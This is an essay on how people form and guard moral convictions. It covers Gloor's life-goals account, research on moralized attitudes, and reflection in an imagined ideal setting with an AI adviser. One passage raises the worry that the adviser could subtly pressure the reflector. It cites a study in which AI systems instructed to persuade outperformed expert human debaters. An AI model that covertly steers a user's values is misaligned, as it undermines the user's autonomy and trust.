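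Many people care deeply about something without reaching this stage. Gloor's example is a doctor who works hard to save lives at the hospital but never asks whether another career, or donating part of her salary, would save more. He calls her aim a life plan. If she left medicine for another satisfying job, she would probably see the move as a natural step. People who lose a life goal are more likely to say that their past self feels like a different person.

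People can abandon even a life goal. Gloor mentions some who burn out after neglecting their own needs for too long, and others who give up their goals under torture. His account also explains some convictions that a person might be better off without. He imagines a woman with agoraphobia whose life goal centres on spending happy moments close to home. The goal suits her self-image and spares her distress, and she may defend it as part of who she is. Gloor suspects, as an observer might, that it is only a way of coping with her fear, but he doubts that anyone can draw a sharp line between unhealthy life goals and merely unusual ones.

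### Planning mode

Gloor uses the term "planning mode" for the way people choose between possible futures. For example, when he decides whether to go skiing or stay at home on a winter weekend, he pictures the fun on the slopes, but also the cold, the queues and the smell of cheese and sweat in a crowded restaurant. He also pictures a warm, easy weekend indoors, and the nagging feeling that he ought to be more active.

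A man choosing between a weekend of skiing and a weekend at home probably knows already which would be more comfortable. The difficulty is deciding how much comfort matters compared with leading an active life, and he has no official list of criteria to consult. So he redescribes the options until one seems clearly right. If he settles on skiing, he comes to see staying warm at home as "lazy and boring" and being cold as a chance to toughen up. He knows he has decided when he no longer fears that he is giving in to social pressure or a weakness of character.

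Gloor thinks people choose careers and life goals in much the same way. Hannah can imagine herself at 60, having given away a tenth of everything she earned, or with a larger house and no such commitment. She can choose between these lives without working out which would be happier. According to Gloor, people adopt a life goal when committing to it is what satisfies them most at the time, even if they expect it to make their lives harder.

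Redescribing the options can help her keep the goal, because she can come to see a demanding life as a meaningful one. But it can also help her abandon the goal at 45, when she may describe forgetting about strangers as being realistic and feel just as comfortable with that choice. So having no doubts is weak evidence that a choice is her own, since people at the conformist firm may have none either.

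Gloor bases all this on introspection. The term "planning mode" makes the process sound more deliberate than he thinks it is. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, he says that forming convictions is only partly voluntary. Sometimes a person learns the details of a debate and can't help feeling confident about the answer. He writes that once someone sees the options clearly, she finds that she either has strong opinions about them or doesn't.

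Hannah can mostly control what she does beforehand. She can read about aid, meet the people it is for, and imagine living by one view or the other. Gloor also thinks some people form few convictions because they have never practised forming their own views. They take their indecision as a sign that they don't yet understand the question, so they put off practising for longer.

In the comments under the post, Gloor adds that the argument someone gives for a view is often not the main reason she holds it. He is discussing population ethics, which includes the question of whether it is good to create additional happy people. Philosophers have built elaborate theories about this, but Gloor suspects most people who hold one were drawn to it by a strong reaction to a fairly simple case, and he calls the theory "extra furnishing". If he is right, refuting Hannah's argument about distance might not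 change her conviction, because the conviction may rest on something like her memory of the boy she once saw begging.

### What a person cannot bring herself to do

According to Gloor, someone who adopts a life goal may feel unable to consider acting differently. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt had already described a similar experience in *The Importance of What We Care About* (1982) and called it volitional necessity. His example is Martin Luther, who supposedly told his accusers that he could do no other. Luther was physically able to recant and could presumably think of reasons to, but he could not bring himself to do it.

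An addict who hates his addiction may be unable to resist his craving, which he experiences as a force acting against him. The person in Frankfurt's cases also can't bring herself to act differently, but she doesn't want to be able to. Her commitment can therefore feel unavoidable and still seem to be her own.

In a later essay, *On the Necessity of Ideals*, Frankfurt imagines a mother who concludes after careful thought that she should give her child up for adoption. When the time comes, she finds that she can't. She hasn't thought of a new reason to keep the child, but giving the child away is unthinkable for her. She may have discovered what she cares about most, or her feelings may have stopped her from doing what she judged best. Frankfurt's view favours the first reading, though the second is hard to dismiss if the child would have been much better off elsewhere.

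Volitional necessity helps explain why forming a conviction may not feel like a choice, but it only concerns what a person can bring herself to do now. A conviction also involves guarding an opinion against future change. Hannah at 25 may find it unthinkable to stop giving and therefore see no need for precautions. If her values change slowly enough, like Gandhi's after each pill, she could stop at 45 without ever having done anything she found unthinkable at the time.

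### Why people guard moral opinions more than tastes

Peer pressure could change both Gloor's taste in beetroot and his moral convictions, but only a change in his convictions would trouble him much. Once he liked beetroot, he would have no reason to avoid it, just as someone who loses interest in walking no longer needs a walking holiday. But strangers would still need help even if Hannah stopped caring about them.

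This explanation doesn't apply to every taste. Someone who gave up meat for the sake of animals may not want to start enjoying bacon again, because enjoying it would make her more likely to eat it. She has a reason to protect her current taste because something she cares about depends on it.

Psychologists have studied how moral opinions differ from tastes by asking people how they see their own attitudes. They call an attitude a "moral conviction" when a person sees it as based on her core beliefs about right and wrong. Gloor uses "conviction" differently, so "moralized attitude" is a clearer name for what the psychologists measure.

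In 2005, Linda Skitka and colleagues measured moral conviction by asking people how far their feelings about an issue were "connected to your core moral beliefs or convictions". Later versions of the scale also ask whether the feelings rest on fundamental questions of right and wrong, or on moral principles, with answers from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much). *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021), a review of this research, argues that psychologists shouldn't decide in advance which issues are moral. One person may see abortion as a question of fundamental right and wrong, while another only wants it to be available in case she needs it.

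The review distinguishes moralized attitudes from preferences and conventions. People usually tolerate others with different preferences. They think it is wrong to break a convention, such as driving on the right in the United States, but they don't object when people in Britain drive on the left. They expect moral rules to apply everywhere. Children as young as 39 months can tell moral rules from conventions.

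The same issue can move from one category to another. Over the last 50 or 60 years, many people have come to see smoking as a moral matter rather than a matter of taste. Skitka and colleagues also point out that the first legal restrictions on abortion in the United States came from concerns about medical licensing and from doctors who wanted less competition from midwives and homeopaths, and had little to do with morality.

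People also tend to think that their moralized attitudes are objectively true. Morgan and Skitka (2020) combined three studies covering 21 issues, with more than 4,600 responses. The more strongly people moralized an attitude, the more they saw it as an objective fact (a correlation of 0.50) and as something that applies to everyone (0.44). This helps to explain why people would be unhappy to lose a moralized attitude. They would expect losing it to make them mistaken, rather than just to change their tastes, as when someone stops liking beetroot.

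The identity step in Gloor's account also has some support. In *Understanding the functional basis of moral conviction*, Novak and Skitka (2025) asked 320 American students about same-sex marriage, gun control and capital punishment. For each issue, the students rated how far their attitude reflected their "true self" (personal identity) and how far it reflected social concerns such as being a good group member or avoiding rejection (social identity). Taken separately, each rating was associated with how much students moralized the attitude. When both were in the same statistical model, personal identity strongly predicted moralization (standardized coefficients between 0.61 and 0.63), but social identity predicted almost none of it (0.03 or less).

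Two further studies, one of which included participants in India, produced the same pattern. However, the questions about personal identity referred to "internal guiding principles", which is close to asking whether an attitude is moral. The ratings were also all self-reports, and people may not know how much their friends influenced their views. Hannah might sincerely say that her view expresses her true self even if she adopted it because a group of generous people made her welcome. Novak and Skitka measured what people think their attitudes express, whereas Gloor's account is also about how people came to hold those attitudes.

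### Pressure, labels and time

In 2012, Nicholas Aramovich, Brad Lytle and Skitka tested whether people are more likely to resist a majority when they see an issue as moral. At least a day before the experiment, students reported whether they supported using extreme stress techniques on suspected terrorists and how much they saw this as a moral question. They then joined what they believed was an online discussion with other students from their university. The participant always answered last, after everyone else had given the same opposing opinion. According to Novak and Skitka, students who had moralized their attitude more strongly were less likely to give way to the majority, even after the researchers accounted for other measures of attitude strength.

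Other studies have found that people do give way on moral questions. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* describes an experiment by Kundu and Cummins in which participants went along with the majority's answers to moral dilemmas. In another, people judging possible penalties in a case of sexual harassment agreed with inappropriate ones 46% of the time. These findings may be compatible with the torture study, since someone can be unsure about an unfamiliar dilemma even if it is obviously a moral one. Hannah would probably give way less easily on her view about strangers than on a judgment about a case she had just read.

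A person who sees an attitude as moral may resist changing it because she is also stubborn or well informed. To test whether seeing an attitude as moral has its own effect, Andrew Luttrell and colleagues ran experiments in 2016 in which they led some participants to believe that an attitude they already held had a moral basis, and led others to believe that it had a different one. Seeing the attitude as moral was enough to make it harder to change, as Luttrell notes on the page for an episode of his podcast, *Opinion Science*. In "Making It Moral" (*The Jury Expert*, 2016), Luttrell adds that people are also more likely to act on attitudes they see as moral.

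If so, Hannah could strengthen her view just by reminding herself that it is a moral one. But this would presumably work for a bad opinion too, so it fails the test of content, as peer pressure does. The label may help her keep a view she has good reason to hold, but it doesn't give her another reason to hold it.

The torture discussion lasted a single session, but Hannah is worried about the next twenty years. Luttrell and Togans (2021) questioned the same people more than once to see whether moralized attitudes also change less over time. Overall, they found that these attitudes were more stable, but how much more depended on the topic. So Hannah can't assume that moralizing her view about strangers will make it as durable as someone else's view about the death penalty.

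These results are consistent with the clipboard experiment, in which strong moral opinions in general gave people no protection. Skitka's scale measures moral conviction about one issue at a time, and Skitka and colleagues' review excluded studies that average across issues.

### Sacred values

People consider some values, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock calls sacred values, too important even to compare with money or convenience. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock and colleagues asked people to judge a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on saving a sick boy or on the hospital's other needs. Participants thought less of him if he took a long time to decide, even if he then saved the boy. They thought better of him for taking a long time when he had to choose which of two children to save.

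People may guard a sacred value by disapproving of anyone who considers trading it away, including themselves. They will also pay to act on their moral views. *The Interaction of Economic Rewards and Moral Convictions* cites a study in which people with strong moral convictions about Wal-Mart's business practices were willing to pay more for what they bought.

But such refusals aren't always final. Tetlock found that some people who opposed a market in human organs softened when they heard that it would save lives and that poor patients would get help with the cost. The new description let them compare lives with lives instead of lives with money. They might have learned something, since the description drew their attention to patients they had overlooked. But a skilled persuader could also use such a description to get past their defences, and the change of mind alone wouldn't show which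 had happened.

### How attitudes gain and lose their moral character

Researchers don't agree on what makes people start to see an issue as moral. Decety and colleagues say that people may come to feel disgust, outrage or guilt about it, or may connect it with something they already believe is wrong. In *Attitude moralization*, Skitka, Wisneski and Brandt review two experiments and a field study and conclude that the process is probably neither intuitive nor rooted in perceptions of harm.

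*Attitude Moralization Within Polarized Contexts* gives harm a larger role. It used the Dutch controversy over Zwarte Piet, a companion of Saint Nicholas traditionally played in blackface. Participants rated how far they saw their position as a moral conviction before and after reading statements from a group, and reported any anger, contempt or disgust they felt towards that group. The researchers interpret moralization as an emotional response by which people protect their values when they see signs that someone is harming others. Both explanations could be right for different issues, and moralization may work differently in a dispute that has already divided a country than on a topic few people have thought about.

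People can also come to see an issue as less of a moral one. Skitka and colleagues call this demoralization and consider it a promising subject for future research. Some of the clearest experimental evidence comes from *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes* (2022), by Rabia Kodapanakkal and colleagues. In three experiments, American adults read arguments against new technologies such as crime surveillance and hiring algorithms. Moral arguments and arguments on other grounds, such as cost, both persuaded people, but the moral arguments led them to moralize the issue more, while the others led them to moralize it less.

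Most of the participants had probably not built their lives around a view about hiring algorithms, so the results may not apply to something like Hannah's giving. Still, they suggest another way her view could weaken. Her colleagues might discuss her donations only in terms of tax relief and administrative costs, without ever claiming that strangers count less. She could still agree that strangers matter as much as neighbours but come to think of giving as a financial choice, and then she would have less reason to mind if she stopped.

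### What happens when a good argument comes along

Wei Dai, a reader who has written a lot about how to approach unsolved problems in philosophy, worried that keeping a conviction would mean hard-coding it or refusing to listen. Gloor replied that a conviction is mainly a matter of confidence. If so, a person can have a conviction even if some argument would change her mind, as long as she is unlikely to encounter such an argument.

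This kind of confidence can be accurate or inaccurate. Suppose Hannah has 20 moral opinions and is 95% sure of each that she will still hold it in ten years. If her confidence is well calibrated, she should expect to give up about one of them. If the chances are independent, the probability that she keeps all 20 is

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

She should therefore expect about a 64% chance of changing her mind about at least one opinion. Giving up one wouldn't show that she had been overconfident, but giving up eight almost certainly would. She can also recall the opinions that, at 18, she was sure she would never abandon, and count how many she still holds.

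In his reply to Wei Dai, Gloor says such confidence might be justified if Hannah understands the main options well enough to think she is unlikely to meet an argument that upsets her view, or a better way of framing the question. In the post itself, he suggests checking whether she could describe an opposing view so well that its supporters would take her for one of them. If she can do this for the best critics of foreign aid, she has probably met most of the arguments that could change her mind. She would have little idea what those critics would say if she had heard only the jokes at lunch.

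But calibration doesn't rule out hard-coding. Hannah could make herself 99.9% sure of keeping her view by never reading a critic again, and her prediction would probably be correct. If anything rules this out, it is Gloor's willingness to change his mind by a process he endorses. If Hannah's procedure for changing her mind includes listening to good critics, avoiding them to protect her view would break her own rules.

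A commenter on *The Life-Goals Framework* thought someone could have a life goal, which by definition she cares about not losing, and still be quite happy to fall in love with a person whose honest, interesting conversation led her to change it. Gloor replied that a life goal can have a stable core and flexible parts. His example was a utilitarian who decides in advance that if he ever falls in love, he may start to care about something besides utilitarianism. Gloor admitted that this could make the rest of the goal harder to preserve. The more kinds of change Hannah is willing to accept, the less her conviction protects, but if she accepts none, Wei Dai's worry about hard-coding applies to her after all.

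### Moralized attitudes and convictions

What Gloor calls convictions overlap a good deal with what the psychologists call moralized attitudes, because people are likely to guard opinions that they see as moral and as part of themselves. But Gloor defines a conviction by how a person treats an opinion, while the psychologists define a moralized attitude by what she thinks it is based on. The experiments therefore don't necessarily show how well convictions in Gloor's sense hold up.

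A man might give his opposition to the death penalty the highest rating on Skitka's scale without ever having wondered whether he will keep it. He has a moralized attitude but no conviction. The reverse is less common, because a conviction is by definition a moral opinion, but Hannah might protect a view that she holds only tentatively and rate it 3 out of 5. Many people also do little about the attitudes they moralize. *Social movements and collective behavior* cites an analysis of 36 studies, with 24,708 participants, in which moral conviction or a sense of obligation correlated at 0.36 with taking part in protests. That is a substantial link, but other things must account for most of the difference between people who protest and people who don't.

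People usually regard a moralized attitude as a fact, whereas Gloor thinks someone can have a firm conviction and accept that well-informed people might never share it. A correlation of 0.50 is consistent with some people doing this, but they are probably not typical of the participants in these studies.

The difference matters most when a person hears a good argument. A conviction in Gloor's sense should withstand social pressure, such as office jokes, but yield to an argument that the person would accept under her own procedure. The torture experiment addressed only the first requirement, by showing that moralized attitudes resist a unanimous group. It could not distinguish a student who ignored the majority because she had thought carefully about torture from one who would have ignored any argument.

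Decety and colleagues report that people who have strongly moralized an issue tend to be unwilling to look for information that might correct them. This is close to the refusal to listen that worried Wei Dai, and people seem to do it without deciding to. If Hannah moralizes her view about strangers, she may need less help resisting her colleagues' jokes, but she will probably have to try harder to listen to the thoughtful critic at her firm.

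## Why open-ended reflection may not settle a person's values

Gloor thinks a lack of time and help only partly explains why people are unsure of their values. Suppose Hannah has a job and few free evenings, so she will hear only a few of the arguments about what people owe to strangers. She might decide to keep an open mind until she has enough time and help to find out what she really values. But in his view, even under the best conditions he can imagine, she would have to make decisions that more thinking couldn't settle, and those decisions could affect which values she ended up with.

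### An ideal place to think

In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor describes a comfortable place to think, such as a mansion by a lake in the forest, where a person can stay as long as she likes while the rest of the world is paused. She has an AI adviser that is far more intelligent than any human and knows the various schools of philosophy. Its designers have tried to make it neutral about values, but Gloor notes that complete neutrality may be impossible, because nobody can do philosophy without some view about how to do it.

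The adviser answers questions and runs simulations. Hannah could talk to a simulated philosopher, or study where other people's reflection led them and how their views depended on their lives. She could check herself for bias by living for a while as a man, or as someone born into a much poorer family. She could also experiment on copies of herself. For example, one copy might discover effective altruism in Oxford and another in San Francisco, and both would write reports on what they came to believe. If a copy learned something it couldn't put into words, Hannah could let it choose her values.

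At the end, Hannah or the copy she has chosen tells the adviser precisely what she values. On this account, those are her idealized values.

Gloor separates the reflection environment from the reflection strategy. The environment is everything the house makes possible, and the strategy is how a guest uses it: what she asks, which experiments she runs and when she stops. One guest might read for a century before forming an opinion, while another spends a fortnight checking the opinions she arrived with. Gloor leaves nearly all of these choices to the guest. He also considers an environment that leaves her almost no choice, where the adviser asks a fixed series of yes-or-no questions and assigns her values based on her answers. The designers could make sure that this quiz never produced a fanatic. But Gloor wouldn't want to take it, and he expects many people to feel the same, because they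 wouldn't understand the process well enough to control the result.

Hannah can't go to the house, but she can try to guess what she would conclude there. That is worth her time if a clearer idea of her values would do more good than whatever else she could be doing.

### Open-minded and conservative strategies

Someone with a fully conservative strategy would arrive at the house with her mind made up and gain nothing from the stay. Someone with a fully open-minded strategy would learn as much as she could without favouring any view, including her own views about how to reason. Most people would be somewhere in between. Hannah might hold on to her opinion about strangers but have no fixed view on how much animals count. Gloor thinks both extremes are a bad idea for the vast majority of people.

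He attributes the differences partly to temperament, since some people find unanswered questions harder to live with, and partly to whether someone has already built her self-image around a view. The result of a conservative strategy is also easier to predict, because a person who guards some of her opinions already knows roughly what she will conclude. An open-minded person may not even know how to approach the question, and has to hope that this will become clear once she starts reflecting.

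An open-minded strategy is clearly better for someone who doesn't yet know what the options are. For example, someone who has never heard the case for caring about animals shouldn't settle his view of them before hearing it. Gloor points out that intelligent and otherwise decent people have often failed to notice moral catastrophes going on around them, and he expects better conditions for thinking to lead to more discoveries like these. So he would not advise Hannah to stop listening, and his doubts are about what happens after she has heard everything worth hearing.

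### The argument about ending

However open-minded Hannah is at first, she can't give the adviser an answer until she rules some views out and stops reconsidering them. Her strategy therefore has to become more conservative towards the end, which Gloor describes as forming convictions.

A person reflecting on her values would know when to stop if there were one correct answer and she could come to recognise it. She would also know if there were no moral truths but open-minded reflection would always lead her to the same values. In both cases, she could rule out the alternatives as she learned more. Gloor doubts that this would happen reliably. Several views might remain plausible after everything she learned, and she would then have no sign that it was time to stop.

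Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, illustrate the difficulty with a computer model of people who try to make their principles fit their judgments about particular cases. Philosophers call this fit reflective equilibrium. Each simulated person starts with a principle and sorts cases one at a time. Some cases come with an intuition about the right verdict. When an intuition and the principle conflict, the person can change the principle, ignore the intuition or come back to the case later.

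To make sure every simulated person finished, Baumgaertner and Lassiter made each verdict permanent and let nobody consider a case more than twice. By the second time, the program has deleted the intuition that caused the trouble. Without the limit, they explain, a person could keep reclassifying cases forever in search of an equilibrium that didn't exist. The simulated people always finish only because the program stops them from reopening questions. Real people might settle without such a rule, but the model gives no reason to assume they would.

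This doesn't mean Hannah needs convictions early. A jury has to reach a verdict eventually, but that is no reason for jurors to decide during the opening speeches. Hannah could stay undecided for a thousand years and settle everything at the very end.

Even then, Hannah might not need a conviction. If two views still seemed equally good to her, she could ask the adviser to give each half the weight, or let her copies vote. Her answer would be final because the process was over, whether or not she felt strongly about it. Outside the house, nobody needs a final answer from her. She has to decide where to send this month's donation, but she can act on her best guess and send the next one somewhere else.

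Gloor has a better argument for settling some questions early. Before Hannah can reflect, she has to decide how to do it, and this commits her to some view of what good reflection is. If she is qualified to make that decision at the start, it is hard to see why she isn't also qualified to settle some moral questions then. She may even be better qualified for those, because she has thought about helping strangers for years but has never designed a series of simulated lives.

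Hannah could reply that she can choose a method without guarding it. She might invite her friends for the first ten years, then send them home and see whether she still agrees with what she wrote while they were there. This would work for decisions she can undo. But some of her early decisions would change her, and a different Hannah would then judge whether they were good.

### Decisions that would shape the result

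Hannah would first have to decide whether to bring anyone with her. Years alone could make her lonely and bored, and her conclusions might suffer. But her friends from the effective altruism movement would be pleased whenever she agreed with them, and she would probably grow more sympathetic to the values of anyone she loved. She had worried about how her colleagues at the firm would influence her opinions, and although she could choose her companions in the house, no group would be neutral.

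The adviser could also make her more intelligent, or let her feel emotions she has never felt. Before each change, she would need to ask whether she trusted the judgment of the person she would become. If she refused every change, she might miss something that only a better mind could understand. If she accepted one, the altered Hannah would decide about the next, and she could end up like Gandhi with his pills.

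Gloor quotes Wei Dai, who notes that people's moral discussions are closely tied to competition, because they argue partly to show that they are clever, loyal or rich. Hannah would have little reason to do this in the house, so she might think more honestly there. But Gloor suggests that competition may also keep people from adopting values they couldn't live by. Someone who never has to earn a living or keep a friend might talk herself into a morality so extreme that she would give it up within a week of going home.

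There would also be no emergencies, because nobody in the house is ill or poor and the world outside is on pause. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares has written about the desperation people feel when they realise they can't work on even the hundredth most serious problem in the world, because 99 worse ones come first. This feeling is a large part of why some people devote their lives to altruism, but it would make little sense in the house. Gloor suspects that people there would be more likely to see themselves as protectors of a wonderful future than as opponents of injustices happening now. He leaves open whether this would be good or bad. Calm people often think more clearly, but someone who has forgotten what an emergency feels like may have lost sight of something important. Hannah could hardly settle this by reflecting, because she would have to be either calm or desperate while she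 did it, and her state could affect her answer.

The order in which Hannah heard the arguments could matter too, as it did for the philosophers who read about trolleys. Gloor mentions that this may be because people become more attached to their principles each time everything they have learned so far fits together. The books Hannah read first would then have an advantage over the later ones. Gloor has also noticed that effective altruists' moral views tend to vary with where they live and what they read first.

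The rules of Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model show how this can happen even to someone who makes no mistakes. Suppose Hannah describes cases by four features: whether the person in need is nearby, whether the need is serious, whether helping is easy, and whether she is the only one who can help. Her standard example of a duty to help is a nearby person in serious need whom she could easily help, though others could help too. Her principle is that she must help in any case that differs from this example in at most one feature.

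Now she considers two new cases:

- **The famine.** Someone far away is in serious need. Hannah can help cheaply, and nobody else can. This differs from her example in two features, so her principle doesn't require her to help, but she feels strongly that she must.
- **The operation.** Someone far away is in serious need. Helping is expensive, and others could do it. This also differs in two features, and she has no particular feeling about it.

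If she considers the famine first, she has to change her standard example to cover it. She can do this either by moving the person in the example far away or by making herself the only possible helper. Suppose she prefers the first change whenever she has the choice. When she then considers the operation, it differs from her new example only in cost, so she concludes that she must pay for it.

If she considers the operation first, her original principle doesn't require her to pay. She doesn't feel otherwise, so she accepts this conclusion and, by the rules of the model, keeps it. When she then considers the famine, she can no longer move the person in her example far away, because her principle would then cover the operation too. She makes herself the only possible helper in the example instead.

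| Order | Standard example at the end | Must she help in the famine? | Must she pay for the operation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famine, then operation | Far away, serious, cheap, others could help | Yes | Yes |
| Operation, then famine | Nearby, serious, cheap, only she can help | Yes | No |

She had the same cases, intuitions and preferences both times. A real person, unlike the one in the model, could go back and reconsider the operation, and she might then reach the same view whichever case came first. But she would again need some way of knowing when to stop reconsidering.

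In their simulations, Baumgaertner and Lassiter counted how many different equilibria a group of ten people reached. When the ten started with different principles, they usually ended with nearly ten different equilibria. Many groups diverged even when everyone started with the same principle. They diverged more when more of the cases came with intuitions, because each conflict gave people another chance to change their principles in different ways. Groups came close to agreement only when they shared a great deal, including their starting principle, their way of handling conflicts and the order of the cases. These results come from a very simple method, in which each case was a string of five yes-or-no features and the simulated people never talked to one another. Real people have richer reasons for their judgments and might agree more often, but they also have many more ways to revise a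 principle.

Hannah could check for such effects by giving each of her copies the same books in a different order. If the copies disagreed, she would know the order had mattered, but not which copy to believe.

She would have a similar problem with the wording of the adviser's explanations, since wording also swayed the philosophers. The adviser could give her two versions of each explanation, but if she leaned one way after the first and the other way after the second, she would still have to decide which reaction to trust.

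### What could go wrong

The decisions so far have no obviously correct answer. Gloor also lists things that would plainly be bad and that a careful enough person could in theory avoid. The strangeness of the place and the enormous number of options might lead Hannah to have a breakdown, or to lock in the next plausible set of values just to be done. Her copies might refuse to cooperate, since a copy may not want to spend a lifetime in poverty for her research. An outsider might simulate her stay to try to influence the result. She might also try a few simulated pleasures and never return to her questions, as in Gloor's addiction trap.

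Searching for arguments would be risky too. Suppose Hannah asks the adviser for whichever moral arguments persuade the most people. She would get some very good ones, and perhaps some persuasive only in the way Gloor's sweet is. Both kinds would convince her, so she couldn't tell them apart by how convincing they were.

She would also depend heavily on the adviser, which might put subtle pressure on her if its designers had failed to make it neutral or if it acted on a mistaken idea of what she valued. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that in text conversations about UK policies, AI systems instructed to persuade people shifted their views 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did. Gloor's adviser isn't supposed to persuade anyone, but Hannah would rely on it for years and would find it hard to notice if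 it favoured one side.

She could take precautions, such as limiting her time in simulations, refusing to search for persuasive arguments, or having a second adviser check the first. But a ban on persuasive arguments would exclude some sound ones, and a second adviser might share the first one's faults. To decide which precautions were worth their drawbacks, she would have to make more judgments of the kind she had hoped the house would make unnecessary.

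### When two runs disagree

Suppose Hannah avoids all these dangers and goes through the whole process twice, starting each time exactly as she is now. The only difference is the order in which she reads two books.

In the first run, she begins with a book about a couple who could have a happy child but don't want one. She thinks they wrong nobody by staying childless, because no child exists to miss out. She concludes that helping people matters, but that it doesn't matter whether anyone creates more of them, however happy they would be. The second book describes a planet that could hold either a flourishing civilisation or nothing. She feels drawn to the civilisation, but decides she has been picturing its people as if they already existed and had something to lose.

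In the second run, she reads about the planet first. An empty planet seems a terrible waste to her, and she concludes that happy lives make the world better even if nobody would have missed them. When she then reads about the couple, she still thinks it is acceptable for them to stay childless, but only because raising a child would demand so much of them.

Both Hannahs have read the same pages, and each can explain away the intuition that seems to count against her view. If neither has made a mistake, there may be no fact about whether the present Hannah thinks that creating happy people matters. Her values on this question would then be under-defined, meaning that nothing about her beliefs and psychology determines which set of values is hers. They would also be under-defined if every run ended with Hannah knowing all the facts and still having no opinion.

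Gloor says this is a matter of degree. If Hannah went through the process 100 times and reached the same view 97 times, she could reasonably call it hers and treat the other three results as flukes, but she couldn't if the results split 50 to 50.

In the comments under the post, Gloor explains why questions about creating people are especially likely to divide her. For a wise and powerful ruler who looks after a fixed number of people, giving them what they want is a fairly good rule. But if the ruler can also create people, what people want depends on who exists, so the rule doesn't settle how many people to create, or which ones. Some possible people would be very grateful to be alive, while others would enjoy their lives but think it would have been fine if they had never been born. Gloor observes that people have strong and opposite intuitions about such questions, and he can't see that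 either side is making a mistake. Someone who believes in a single moral truth could reply that nobody has found the mistake yet.

### When under-defined values matter

The two Hannahs' disagreement often makes no practical difference. Both would save a child who was already ill, so Hannah can leave the question about happy people unanswered when choosing between two hospitals. The question matters if she must choose between helping people who are alive now and reducing the risk of human extinction. The Hannah who thinks the empty planet is a terrible waste has an extra reason to prevent extinction, because extinction would also prevent all the happy lives that might have come later.

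Even then, Gloor sees a problem only if the person would have approached her reflection differently if she had understood her situation. He imagines someone who believes in a single moral truth and therefore avoids forming opinions on anything that well-informed people dispute. She distrusts her own intuitions and waits for the answer to emerge. If she learned that there was probably no such truth, and that waiting might leave her without definite values, she would start forming her own views. Her values are under-defined because of a false assumption, so she has a reason to regret that.

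Another person might avoid disputed opinions on principle, whatever the truth about morality, and keep doing so after hearing all this. Gloor doesn't object to that, or to people who don't care about the questions that divide the experts. In his view, someone who knows that her values may turn out to be under-defined, and accepts this, isn't making a mistake.

This may understate the practical problems. A woman who is content to have no view on extinction still has to divide up her donations, and she could spend one year's money undoing what she funded the year before. If her view depends on which book she reads first, then whoever recommends that book can choose her view for her, perhaps without her ever noticing. Hannah wanted to protect her opinions from this sort of influence. If the woman cares about the decision, she has some reason to settle the question herself, even if she could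 just as reasonably have settled it the other way.

### Creating oneself

Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion, which Gloor quotes at length. The opinions of a person's imagined wiser selves have authority only if she chooses to give it to them, so she can't spend her whole life trying to work out what an ideal version of herself would want. Carlsmith writes that "you must actively create yourself, often in the here and now."

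Gloor adds that more knowledge and more time to think wouldn't change what it is like to decide what to value. At 25, Hannah worries that she may be approaching moral questions the wrong way. Gloor thinks many people would still have this worry in the house, even if they had expected the answers to become obvious there, because they would still have to make difficult choices at every stage with no guarantee of choosing correctly.

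Hannah could put off creating herself until she was inside the house, but by then she would already have become someone who trusts the process more than her own moral opinions. That may suit her, and Gloor thinks there are strong arguments for staying at least moderately open-minded. But he argues that trusting the process is also a choice, and that some people would reasonably choose otherwise.

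When Hannah sets about creating herself, she already cares about strangers, dislikes contradicting herself and remembers a boy who was begging. These rule out most of the values she could in principle adopt. Her remaining choice is like that of a novelist halfway through a book, who can see several good endings and many bad ones.

### Fallible now and fallible later

An obvious reply is that Hannah is 25, has read a handful of books and has probably made mistakes she can't yet see. She would know far more in the house, so it seems foolish to settle anything before she enters. The dangers there seem to be a weak objection to waiting, because an ideal reflector would avoid them.

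Gloor grants that this has some merit and is unsure what to make of it. But Hannah wouldn't be an ideal reflector, and she could make mistakes in the house just as she could now. If that risk is a reason to put off forming convictions, it is also a reason not to expect too much from reflecting there. People who trust open-ended reflection completely are comparing their actual selves with someone who never makes mistakes.

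If Hannah settles on a mistaken view now and protects it only moderately, she may still come across something that shows her she was wrong. A mistake made in the house could be permanent, because she hands over a final answer at the end. But she would have many more ways to catch a mistake there before she answered, such as comparing the reports of copies who had taken different routes.

She needs to compare how reliable each judgment is on a particular question. Suppose she is 70% sure that she would keep her present view about creating happy people after reflecting without any mistakes. She also thinks a real stay in the house has an 85% chance of going well, and for simplicity she assumes that it would give her the wrong answer if it didn't. She should then rely on the stay for this question, because it is more likely to give her the right answer. But if she is 95% sure that she would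 still want to help strangers at all, she should keep that view, because the stay would be more likely to spoil it than to correct it. This comparison makes sense only if reflecting without mistakes would lead to one answer. It might not on a question like the one about the two books, in which case the percentages wouldn't measure anything.

Gloor expects people to divide their opinions in roughly this way. Someone may begin open-ended reflection surer that she wants her life to be about other people than that she could design a perfect procedure for deciding the matter, yet still want to learn more about population ethics before she commits to a theory.

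## Whether convictions make sense without a single moral truth

Hannah may be more confident that she wants to help strangers than that years of ideal reflection would improve on that goal. A realist can answer that being confident in a moral opinion doesn't make it true. Anti-realists don't think moral opinions can be true in the realist's sense, so they have to explain why anyone should keep a moral opinion when other careful people prefer different ones.

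### The realist case against guarding opinions

If there is a moral truth, Hannah should become firm in her view about strangers only once she can see that it is right. Gloor accepts this in *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* and adds that talk of safeguarding opinions would then seem out of place, since the aim would be to form convictions only about the correct principles.

Guarding an opinion sooner is risky because loyal friends and payroll donations protect mistaken opinions just as well as correct ones. Suppose ten careful people hold ten incompatible views about what we owe to strangers. At most one is right, so if all ten guard their views, at least nine are protecting a mistake, and those nine may feel just as sure as the tenth. Such mistakes can also harm other people. If Hannah is wrong about strangers and never finds out, her family or her town will go without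 money she owed them, even if she was sincere.

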